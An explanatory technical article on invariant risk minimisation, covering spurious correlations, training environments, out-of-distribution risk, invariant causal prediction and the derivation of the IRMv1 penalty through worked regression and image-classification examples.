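# Invariant risk minimisation, environment partitioning and gradient matching: learning stable rather than spurious correlations

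## Why do trained models pick up correlations that later fail?

Ordinary training picks up any pattern that lowers a model's error, including patterns that vanish or reverse once the model is in use. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is one of a family of methods that aim to make predictions hold up when the data changes. These methods divide the training data into parts, each collected under different conditions, and favour patterns that stay the same in every part. Some use an algorithm to work out the division. Others compare the directions in which different parts of the data change the model during training.

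*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM with a thought experiment. Someone collects photographs of cows and camels and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low error, then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. It has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", which was correct for nearly all the training pictures.

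The thought experiment has a basis in real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. Three pictures prove little, but the paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest had an error of 20.83% on new pictures from the same locations and 41.08% on pictures from nine other locations in the region, although the overall mix of species was similar.

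It is harder to tell how much of that gap comes from the background. With empty pictures left out, cropping each photograph to the animal cut the error from about 19% to 8% at familiar locations and from 41% to about 20% at new ones. Even after cropping, the error at new locations was more than double the error at familiar ones. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between locations. Similarly, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that most of the failures of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a benchmark of animals in unusual surroundings were confusions between similar categories. A drop in accuracy in a new setting is a reason to suspect a background shortcut, but it does not establish one.

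### What ordinary training minimises

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, here the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction of the label $y$. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number for how wrong one prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; training uses smoother versions. The risk of a model is its average loss over a whole distribution of data, so with the 0-or-1 loss the risk is just the error rate. Nobody has every photograph of a cow, so ordinary training minimises the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

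$$\hat R(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

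We can view the network as $f = w \circ \Phi$, where the representation $\Phi$ turns the pixels into features, such as the outline of an animal or the colour of the ground, and the classifier $w$ turns those features into a label. Training adjusts both to lower the same average loss. Features enter the representation because they lower that loss, which has no term for why a feature correlates with the label.

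ERM assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this assumption as a contract between training and test. While it holds, the background is good evidence of which animal a picture shows. Suppose half the pictures show cows, the background fits the animal in 85% of pictures, and the best reading of the animal's shape is right in 75%, perhaps because many pictures are blurred. A model that follows the background is wrong on 15% of pictures, and a model that follows the shape is wrong on 25%. If the test pictures come from the same distribution, these are also the test error rates, so forcing the model to ignore the background would make it less accurate.

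*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses this situation using a model with one stable feature and one shortcut. The stable feature agrees with the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ everywhere, while the shortcut agrees with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ varies between data sources. The two features err independently. Li proved that ERM, with a logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, ends up following the shortcut alone once the average training value of $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma$. In the cow example, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the average $\rho$ is 0.7, so the trained model follows the background.

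Whether relying on the background does any harm depends on the test data. If the background still fits the animal in 80% of the new pictures, the model errs on 20% of them, which is still better than the shape rule's 25%. If it fits in 60%, the model errs on 40%, and if it fits in only 10%, the model errs on 90%. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, treats the collapse of ERM outside its training distribution as inevitable. Under Li's formulas, whether the same trained model fails depends on the test set.

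### Environments and the worst case

The IRM literature describes such changes by replacing the single distribution with several. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions (one country, one hospital, one camera), with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Each environment $e$ has its own risk, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that changes or disappears from one environment to another. "Spurious" here does not mean that the correlation is a statistical accident, since the link between cows and grass would still appear in a million more photographs from the same farms.

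Test data is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The quantity that Arjovsky and colleagues want to make small is the OOD risk:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and related ones that nobody has observed. This measure reverses the ranking of the two rules in the cow example. The shape rule errs on 25% of pictures in every environment. If the set includes an environment where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, the background rule errs on every picture there.

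The maximum risk over a set of environments is a strict standard, and what it requires depends on which environments the set includes. Arjovsky and colleagues define the set broadly and include hypothetical conditions, even switching off the Sun. Zhao points out that the goal is impossible if the set includes arbitrary labels, while a set that is too narrow can miss the change that matters in use. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose some kind of input occurs in use but never in training. Two possible worlds could produce the same training data but give that input opposite labels. A learner that has seen only the training data cannot tell which world it is in, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Guaranteeing a low OOD risk therefore requires an assumption about what stays fixed.

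### Changes in the inputs and changes in the link

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either factor can change between environments. When only $P(X)$ changes, which is called covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common but each input keeps its label. When $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, the correct prediction for the same input changes.

The cow on the beach fits both descriptions: a change in $P(X)$ and a change in the link between input and label. A person who sees the whole photograph calls the animal a cow on both grass and sand, so for whole pictures only $P(X)$ has changed. But if the background is the only input, the probability of "cow" given "sand" has gone up. A model that uses only the background therefore faces a changed link, even though the full picture is enough to identify the cow.

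Arjovsky and colleagues use this distinction to explain why ERM often works so well. When people label pictures by looking at them, the pixels nearly determine the label, and that relationship tends to stay the same across environments. They contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient, where the image does not determine the label and the relationship between the two can change.

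In Li's model, if the stable feature is perfect ($\gamma = 1$), the full input always determines the label, but training still puts some weight on the shortcut. When the shortcut weight is zero, the slope of the loss in that direction is $-\bar\rho\,\sigma(-w_Z)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average training correlation, $w_Z$ is the weight on the stable feature and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is always positive. The slope is negative whenever the shortcut helps on average, so a gradient step increases the shortcut weight. At the minimum of the loss, however, this weight is still smaller than $w_Z$, and the classifier makes no errors in any environment. The shortcut can dominate only when the stable feature is noisy.

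That result may be too reassuring, because Li's two features are equally easy to learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small two-layer network on data where one feature is easier to learn than the other. The correct label depends only on whether two input bits differ, but a third bit, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. They proved that SGD learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that this then hinders learning of the true rule. By the end of training, accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to 0% where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, roughly the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the rule. The proof requires the share of examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label to approach zero as the number of input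 bits grows. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule, without forgetting the shortcut.

Simplicity also matters in the cow example, because a patch of green is easier to detect than the outline of an animal seen from an unknown angle. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that spurious features are often the simpler ones.

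Training on very large and varied datasets had not removed this problem by mid-2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues examined errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on ordinary questions about images and identified 124 spurious correlations. For instance, a model may answer "rainy" for a visibly sunny scene because someone is holding an umbrella. They then tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original images, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of that gap is built in, because the images were chosen from one model's mistakes. Scores were somewhat better, from 23% to 51%, on newly generated images with the same misleading features, but those images had also been selected, so the exact size of the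 effect is uncertain. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects the same dependence on backgrounds with models reporting objects that aren't in the picture.

### What shuffling throws away

If models fail because some correlations differ between environments, data that records which environment each example came from should help identify those correlations. Standard practice discards this information, as in MNIST, the best-known dataset of handwritten digits.

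In the late 1980s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began collecting handwriting to test character-recognition systems for the Census Bureau. Bureau employees wrote the digits for the training set, and 500 high-school students in Maryland wrote the digits for a separate test set. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, recounts that the students' digits were significantly more difficult in an evaluation of 46 classifiers. The training and test sets had different writers and used different methods for cutting single digits out of the forms, so they were different environments in the sense used above.

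In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges treated this as a defect. They held that sensible conclusions should not depend on which data is used for training and which for testing, so they mixed the two groups. MNIST has 30,000 training digits and 5,000 public test digits from each group, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. Mixing the groups was sensible for comparing classifiers, and it made the assumption behind ERM roughly true by construction.

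The NIST training set grouped digits by writer, but MNIST mixed them and did not preserve the writers' identities. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) recovered those identities by matching each MNIST image to its NIST original. They found that the mixing had been incomplete. In most of the training file, every second image still follows the original NIST order, so a batch of consecutive images is likely to contain many digits by one person. They advised users to shuffle the file before training.

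The link between the shape of a stroke and the right label can depend on the writer, and a pooled dataset retains only the average link. In an example from Wagstaff, the last digit of a five-digit number could be read as a 9. If each digit comes from a different, randomly chosen writer, the other four don't help to identify it. But if one person wrote all five, the last digit can be compared with a clear 9 in the middle. The two look different, and the last digit's correct label is 5.

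Arjovsky and colleagues object to shuffling data, because nature does not shuffle it. In their example of classifying cows, suppose the photographs come from two countries, with cows on green pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Pooling equal numbers from each gives 85%, which looks like any other regularity in the data. If the countries are kept separate, the link between cows and grass changes from one to the other, while the link between cows and their shape presumably does not. Zhao notes that a shortcut with the same strength in every training environment shows no sign of being unstable. Where the strength does vary, a learner can use the variation, which ERM on pooled data ignores, to identify the correlations that change between environments, drop them, and predict from the rest.

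## What makes a predictor invariant across environments?

The idea of predicting from whatever stays the same comes from statistical research on cause and effect. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, wanted to find the direct causes of an outcome $Y$ among many measured variables. They relied on the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes does not change when an experimenter interferes with other variables but not with $Y$ itself. Economists have discussed this property as "autonomy" since the 1940s.

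Peters and colleagues used the property in reverse, in a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). They took data from several environments, looked for sets of variables given which $Y$ had the same distribution in every environment, and treated those sets as candidates for the direct causes. One of their examples uses measurements of gene activity, some of them from experiments that knocked out other genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C was clearly more variable in the knockout data than in the rest. Once they took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, they could no longer detect a difference. This makes YPL273W a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, but doesn't prove it.

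Invariance holds for direct causes but not always for indirect ones. Rain makes a road wet, and a wet road makes cars skid. If someone builds a roof over the road, rain stops predicting skids, but wetness still predicts them.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others alone. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equations:

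$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2$$
$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2$$
$$X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

The arrows mean that changing $X_1$ changes $Y$, but changing $X_2$ does not. For example, $X_1$ could be the severity of an infection, $Y$ the patient's temperature (measured from the average) and $X_2$ the reading on a thermometer. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ with a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights that least-squares regression gives depend on which inputs it uses.

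| Inputs | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

(The errors in the last two rows really do equal the weights on $X_2$. In this model the two formulas coincide.)

The weights in the last row vary because they depend on $\sigma^2$, which changes with the environment. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ is the sum of the noise in $Y$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the thermometer's noise, with variance 1. The best guess for $Y$ is $X_1$ plus the share of this difference expected to come from the noise in $Y$, which is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. This share is the weight on $X_2$. When $X_1$ is the only input, its weight is 1 for any $\sigma^2$.

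Suppose an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, as if the thermometer had broken. The rule that uses both inputs, with the weights from the first environment, predicts about 909,000. $Y$ is unaffected and is still typically within about five of zero. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is as accurate as before. Since an intervention can make $X_2$ arbitrarily large, any rule with a nonzero weight on $X_2$ has an unlimited worst-case error. The weight on $X_1$ has to be exactly 1 for a similar reason. If an intervention sets $X_1$ to a million, $Y$ also rises to about a million, and a rule with a weight of 0.9 is off by about 100,000.

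The $X_1$ rule is safer, but its error in the training environments is 10 to 20 times that of the rules that use $X_2$. If the thermometer keeps working and only $\sigma^2$ changes, the two-input rule from the second environment remains better than the $X_1$ rule until $\sigma^2$ falls below about 0.91. The $X_1$ rule is the right choice only for someone who has to allow for interventions on $X_2$, or for much less noise in $Y$ than the training data contained.

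### The definition

Arjovsky and colleagues extend the idea from choosing among measured variables to learning a representation, because single pixels are not plausible causes of anything. A representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ form an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

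In words, someone who had the data from only one environment, and had to use the features in $\Phi$, could not improve on $w$, whichever environment it was. (The same term covers regression, where $w$ is the final set of weights.)

For squared loss, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities, the best prediction at a given value $h$ of the representation is the average label of the examples with that value. The definition then amounts to

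$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every $h$ that occurs in both. Take the cows and camels again, with equal numbers of each, and let the background fit the animal in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other. If $\Phi$ keeps only the background, the probability of "cow" given green is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. The choice of loss matters here. If the loss were simply the error rate, "green means cow" would be the best background rule in both countries, and the definition would accept it.

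Two kinds of undesirable representation can satisfy this condition. One preserves some mark of the country, such as a local watermark on every picture. The condition compares only values of $h$ that occur in both environments, and the two countries would then have none in common. The other discards all information. If half the pictures in each country show cows, a constant $\Phi$ leads to the same best prediction in both, a 50% chance of a cow. In the regression, always predicting zero is invariant across the two training environments because the average of $Y$ is zero in both. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) therefore reserves the term "optimal invariant predictor" for one that recovers all the invariant features. IRM instead minimises total training risk among invariant predictors, which rules out a constant whenever a more accurate invariant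 predictor exists.

### Why other objectives miss the stable rule

There are older ways to use data from several environments, and the regression example is simple enough to work out what each of them does. A rule with weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$ has the mean squared error

$$R(a,b) = \left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right]\sigma^2 + b^2.$$

ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments minimises the average of the two errors. This is the same as setting $\sigma^2 = 15$, which gives weights of 0.0625 and 0.9375.

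A more cautious learner might minimise the error in the worst training environment. For any fixed weights, the error never falls as $\sigma^2$ rises, so the worst environment is always the one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, and the learner ends up with that environment's weights, 0.048 and 0.952. A common refinement subtracts a baseline from each environment's error so that a noisy environment doesn't dominate. With the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, the solution moves to the weights for $\sigma^2 = 10$, which rely on $X_2$ almost as heavily. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution of such a worst-case objective is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Reweighting the environments cannot remove $X_2$ when $X_2$ is useful in all of them. Worst-case training protects against conditions between those in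 the training data, whereas the $X_1$ rule also works far outside that range.

Another approach, common in domain adaptation (adapting a model to a new data source), looks for features with the same distribution in every environment. This rules out $X_1$, which has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rules out every weighted sum of the two inputs except zero, because the variance of any other sum grows with $\sigma^2$. But a feature can have a stable link to the label even if its distribution changes between environments.

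Matching can also do damage when only the labels change in frequency. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that is perfect in the first, and whose features have the same distribution in both, must predict "positive" half the time in the second, where it can be right on at most 60% of examples. (They put the ceiling at 20%, which seems to be a slip, since even the worst such classifier would get 40% right.)

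A variant compares the distribution of features across environments separately for each label. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) describes this as a commonly adopted criterion. In the regression example, it keeps the effect, $X_2$, and drops the cause, $X_1$, which is worse than rejecting both. Given $Y$, the thermometer reading $X_2$ is always $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so its conditional distribution is the same in both environments, while that of $X_1$ given $Y$ differs.

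ICP also fails here. For every subset of the inputs, it fits a regression and tests whether the residuals, the errors left over after the fit, have the same distribution in every environment. It then reports the variables that all the accepted subsets share. If its assumptions hold and the tests work at the 5% level, the reported variables are all direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. One assumption is that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment, but in this example its variance doubles. Suppose we have 500 examples from each environment and use the faster test that Peters and colleagues propose, which fits one regression to all the data and compares the means and variances of the residuals across environments. The test would almost certainly reject $X_1$ alone, which gives residual variances of 10 and 20. It would usually accept $X_2$ alone, which gives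 0.957 and 0.978, and both inputs together, which give 0.918 and 0.957. These two subsets share only $X_2$, so ICP would name the thermometer reading as a cause of the patient's temperature.

### When an invariant predictor uses causes

The definition of an invariant predictor doesn't mention causes, but Arjovsky and colleagues connect the two by considering only environments produced by valid interventions. An intervention is valid if it keeps the causal graph free of loops, leaves the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of $Y$ around that value within a finite range. The changing noise in the regression example is therefore allowed here, but not in the basic setting of Peters and colleagues, which excludes interventions on $Y$. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it has the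 lowest possible OOD risk, and exactly when it predicts the expected value of $Y$ from the direct causes of $Y$ alone.

That equivalence concerns every valid intervention, but training data covers only a few. Suppose the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 in both training environments, and only the variance of $X_1$ differs between them. The best rule with both inputs is then $\hat Y = (X_1 + X_2)/2$ in each environment. This rule is invariant and has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the $X_1$ rule. A learner that picks the most accurate invariant predictor will choose it, and will fail when the thermometer breaks, because the thermometer worked the same way in both training environments.

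ICP does better on this version of the problem. With enough data, it accepts $X_1$ alone and $X_1$ with $X_2$, rejects $X_2$ alone, and reports the variable common to the accepted sets, $X_1$, which is the true cause. But this rule often yields few variables or none. If all the data comes from one environment, even the empty set passes the test, so ICP reports no causes. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the accepted sets often have no variable in common in practice, and that the number of subsets to check doubles with each additional variable.

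Hidden variables are a further difficulty because an unmeasured common cause can create a stable link between a feature and the label in every observed environment, even though the feature does not cause the label (*The Information-Theoretic Imperative*, 2025). Methods that infer causes from invariance generally have to assume that no such cause exists. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024), for example, assumes no hidden confounder, no intervention on $Y$ and no feedback between variables, among other conditions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) gives a general result on recovering causal structure, but it requires all the noise terms in the system to shift between environments. These conditions are reasonable for a designed experiment but hard to check for a collection of photographs, where the causal graph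 is almost always unknown (Bell and Wang, *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024).

### Predicting causes from effects

In many problems the label causes the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They argue that how a cause produces its effect is usually independent of how common the cause is. If the inputs cause the label, $P(Y \mid X)$ should therefore stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. If the label causes the inputs, $P(X \mid Y)$ is stable instead, and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes whenever the labels become more or less common.

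Suppose a disease causes a certain symptom in 90% of the people who have it, and 10% of healthy people have the symptom too. If half the people tested have the disease, someone with the symptom has a 90% chance of having the disease. If only a tenth of them have it, the chance is 50%. The symptom is not an invariant predictor, even though the biology is the same in both groups. The regression weight on $X_2$ changes in the same way. The thermometer works equally well in both environments, but its best weight rises from 0.952 to 0.976 because $Y$ varies more in the second.

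If the disease were equally common everywhere, the symptom would be an invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues base their analysis of IRM on a model of this kind. The model draws the label with the same probabilities in every environment, then generates two groups of features from it. One group depends on the label in the same way everywhere, while the other's dependence varies. The optimal invariant predictor in this model uses only the stable features, which are effects of the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the data would look the same if the stable features caused the label instead.

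Researchers disagree about the direction of causation in some problems. Arjovsky and colleagues argue, contrary to Schölkopf, that in most image classification the picture is the cause and the human label is the effect. The direction has practical consequences. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed this for text in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, where they asked what must hold for a predictor to ignore some aspect of its input.

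In one example, a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. Here the text causes the votes. If a hidden common cause, such as the type of product, links positive reviews to helpful votes, the predictions must be statistically independent of the review's sentiment. In another example, a model predicts the star rating that a reviewer gave a film, and should ignore the genre. Here the rating causes the text, and the predictions must be independent of genre among films with the same rating. These two requirements are generally incompatible. Training with the wrong one may fail to remove the unwanted dependence or discard useful information. Data from several environments doesn't show which requirement applies unless someone also knows, or assumes, which way the causation runs.

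### "Spurious" and "non-causal"

Much of the literature treats spurious and non-causal correlations as equivalent. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a third variable. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a spurious correlation as one that changes between environments, as the IRM literature does. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Most commonly, in 126 papers, the objection to a correlation was that it does not generalise.

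Whether a correlation is spurious in the statistical sense does not settle whether it is stable across environments. A patient's temperature causes the thermometer reading, so their correlation is not spurious in that sense, yet a learner must ignore it to predict well when the thermometer is broken. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" because they object to recent work applying it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, including effects of the label. Rain is an indirect cause of skidding, but its link with skidding still disappears under a roof. Bell and Wang give an example of a correlation that is stable although neither variable affects the other. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and their correlation is stable enough for a model to predict changes in the tide from the light.

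This undermines arguments that pass from invariance to causation without further assumptions. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to prove that models must encode causal structure to generalise. One step of the proof is that a feature whose link with the label never changed would be "invariant and hence causal". Night-time brightness is a counterexample for any set of environments in which nothing interferes with the moonlight. Adding environments with floodlights on the beach makes the brightness no longer invariant, and the step then holds in this case. So the conclusion depends on which environments are in the set, just as the OOD risk does.

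Wu and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming only that some features predict the outcome in the same way in every environment, "without appealing to causality". This is enough to predict how patients at a new hospital will respond to a treatment if the relationship also holds there, but a doctor who wants to change the outcome still needs to know its causes.

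## How does invariant risk minimisation train for invariance?

IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a constrained problem over the set of training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$. If we number those environments from 1 to $m$, the task is to choose the $\Phi$ and $w$ that minimise

$$R^1(w \circ \Phi) + \cdots + R^m(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^k(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{\bar w} R^k(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for each } k \text{ from 1 to } m.$$

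Without the constraint, this would be ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint is the definition of an invariant predictor, written as an equation.

The problem is hard to solve because it has two levels. The outer level chooses $\Phi$ and $w$, and each constraint contains another minimisation. To check one candidate $\Phi$, we would have to train the best classifier on top of it separately in every environment, then see whether a single $w$ is best in all of them. To improve $\Phi$, we would also need to know how each of those classifiers shifts when $\Phi$ changes slightly. Training a neural network takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, and we would have to repeat this work at every step. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, add that the inner problems can have many equally good solutions, which makes a two-level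 problem much harder.

Shrinking an unstable feature also brings a representation no closer to satisfying the constraint unless the feature is removed completely. In the thermometer regression, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, the representation $(X_1,\ 0.001\,X_2)$ fails as badly as $(X_1, X_2)$, because a classifier can multiply the second feature by 1,000 and recover the full thermometer reading. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow towards removing the feature.

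### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a cost:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e) \right]$$

$D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much this distance counts relative to the training loss.

With squared loss and a linear classifier, the best classifier in each environment has a formula, which comes from what statisticians call the normal equations:

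$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$$

The averages are over environment $e$. The squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$ fails as a choice for $D$, although it is the obvious one. With $\Phi = (X_1,\ cX_2)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the model predicts from $X_1$ alone, and $c$ scales $X_2$ in the representation. A useful penalty would shrink steadily as $c$ approaches zero. But in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best weight on the second feature is $0.909/c$, so the distance grows without limit as $c$ shrinks. When $c$ is exactly zero, the second feature vanishes and the distance drops to zero. The table compares this distance with the replacement that Arjovsky and colleagues chose.

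| $c$ | Squared distance to the best classifier | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Past $c = 1$, the distance keeps falling as $c$ grows, so gradient descent on it would push $c$ away from the right answer. The distance levels off at 0.83 in this example, because the best weight on $X_1$ is 0.091 rather than 1 for any nonzero $c$, although Arjovsky and colleagues say that it approaches zero. They found that even severe regularisation of the regression does not fix the problem.

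The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which divides by a number close to zero when $c$ is small. Multiplying the difference $w - w^e_\Phi$ by $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]$ removes the inverse and gives the penalty in the last column:

$$D_{\mathrm{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \right\|^2$$

This measures how badly $w$ violates the normal equations. It is zero exactly when $w$ is a best classifier in environment $e$. In the example it equals $100c^2$, a smooth curve with its lowest point at $c = 0$.

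### Why the classifier can be the number 1

Training could make the new penalty as small as we like without changing any predictions. For example, multiplying every feature in $\Phi$ by 0.01 and every weight in $w$ by 100 leaves the predictions and the training loss unchanged, but reduces $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ by a factor of 10,000.

The solution uses the same freedom in reverse. Since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier, we can choose $w$ once, keep it fixed, and train only $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues went further and proved that, for linear models, a single fixed number is enough. Write the whole predictor as $v \cdot x$, with one weight in $v$ for each input. They showed that $v$ splits into some representation and a classifier that is optimal on it in every environment if and only if

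$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

To prove one direction, suppose the condition holds, and let the representation be the single number $v \cdot x$, with 1 as the classifier. A different classifier could only rescale the predictions. Since $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v)$ is the slope of the risk under such a rescaling, if it is zero and the risk is convex, no rescaling lowers the risk. For the other direction, linear classifiers on $\Phi$ give a subspace of predictors that includes $v$. If $v$ has the lowest risk among them, the slope of the risk is zero in every direction within that subspace, including the direction of $v$ itself.

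We can solve this condition completely for the thermometer regression. With weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$, it becomes

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

In a single environment, this equation describes an ellipse of acceptable rules, including that environment's own least-squares rule. For it to hold at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the bracket and $b^2$ must each be zero. That leaves $b = 0$ and $a$ equal to 0 or 1, so only "always predict zero" and $\hat Y = X_1$ satisfy the equation in both environments. Their total training errors are 60 and 30, so the causal rule, $\hat Y = X_1$, has the lower risk. ERM, worst-case training, feature matching and ICP all failed to find the causal rule on the same data.

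The two solutions also show why the problem remains awkward to optimise. The rule halfway between them, $0.5\,X_1$, fails the condition, so the acceptable rules are separate points with unacceptable ones in between. The acceptable rule that training reaches can depend on where it starts.

### The IRMv1 objective

The last step extends the penalty beyond squared loss. Up to a constant factor, $D_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the squared gradient of the mean squared error with respect to the classifier. That gradient exists for any differentiable loss, so Arjovsky and colleagues use it in general:

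$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

This formula is IRMv1. $\Phi$ is now the entire model, and $w$ is a "dummy" classifier fixed at 1.0 and used only to define the gradient. If the model has several outputs, the same dummy multiplies all of them. Later work often starts from this formula, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) cites five later papers that build on its penalty.

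In classification, the outputs of $\Phi$ are scores, and multiplying them by a number slightly above 1 makes every prediction more confident. A negative gradient means that the model is underconfident overall in that environment, and a positive one means that it is overconfident. The penalty is zero when the overall level of confidence is right in every environment. It tends to be above zero for a model that relies on an unstable feature, because the feature justifies more confidence in some environments than in others.

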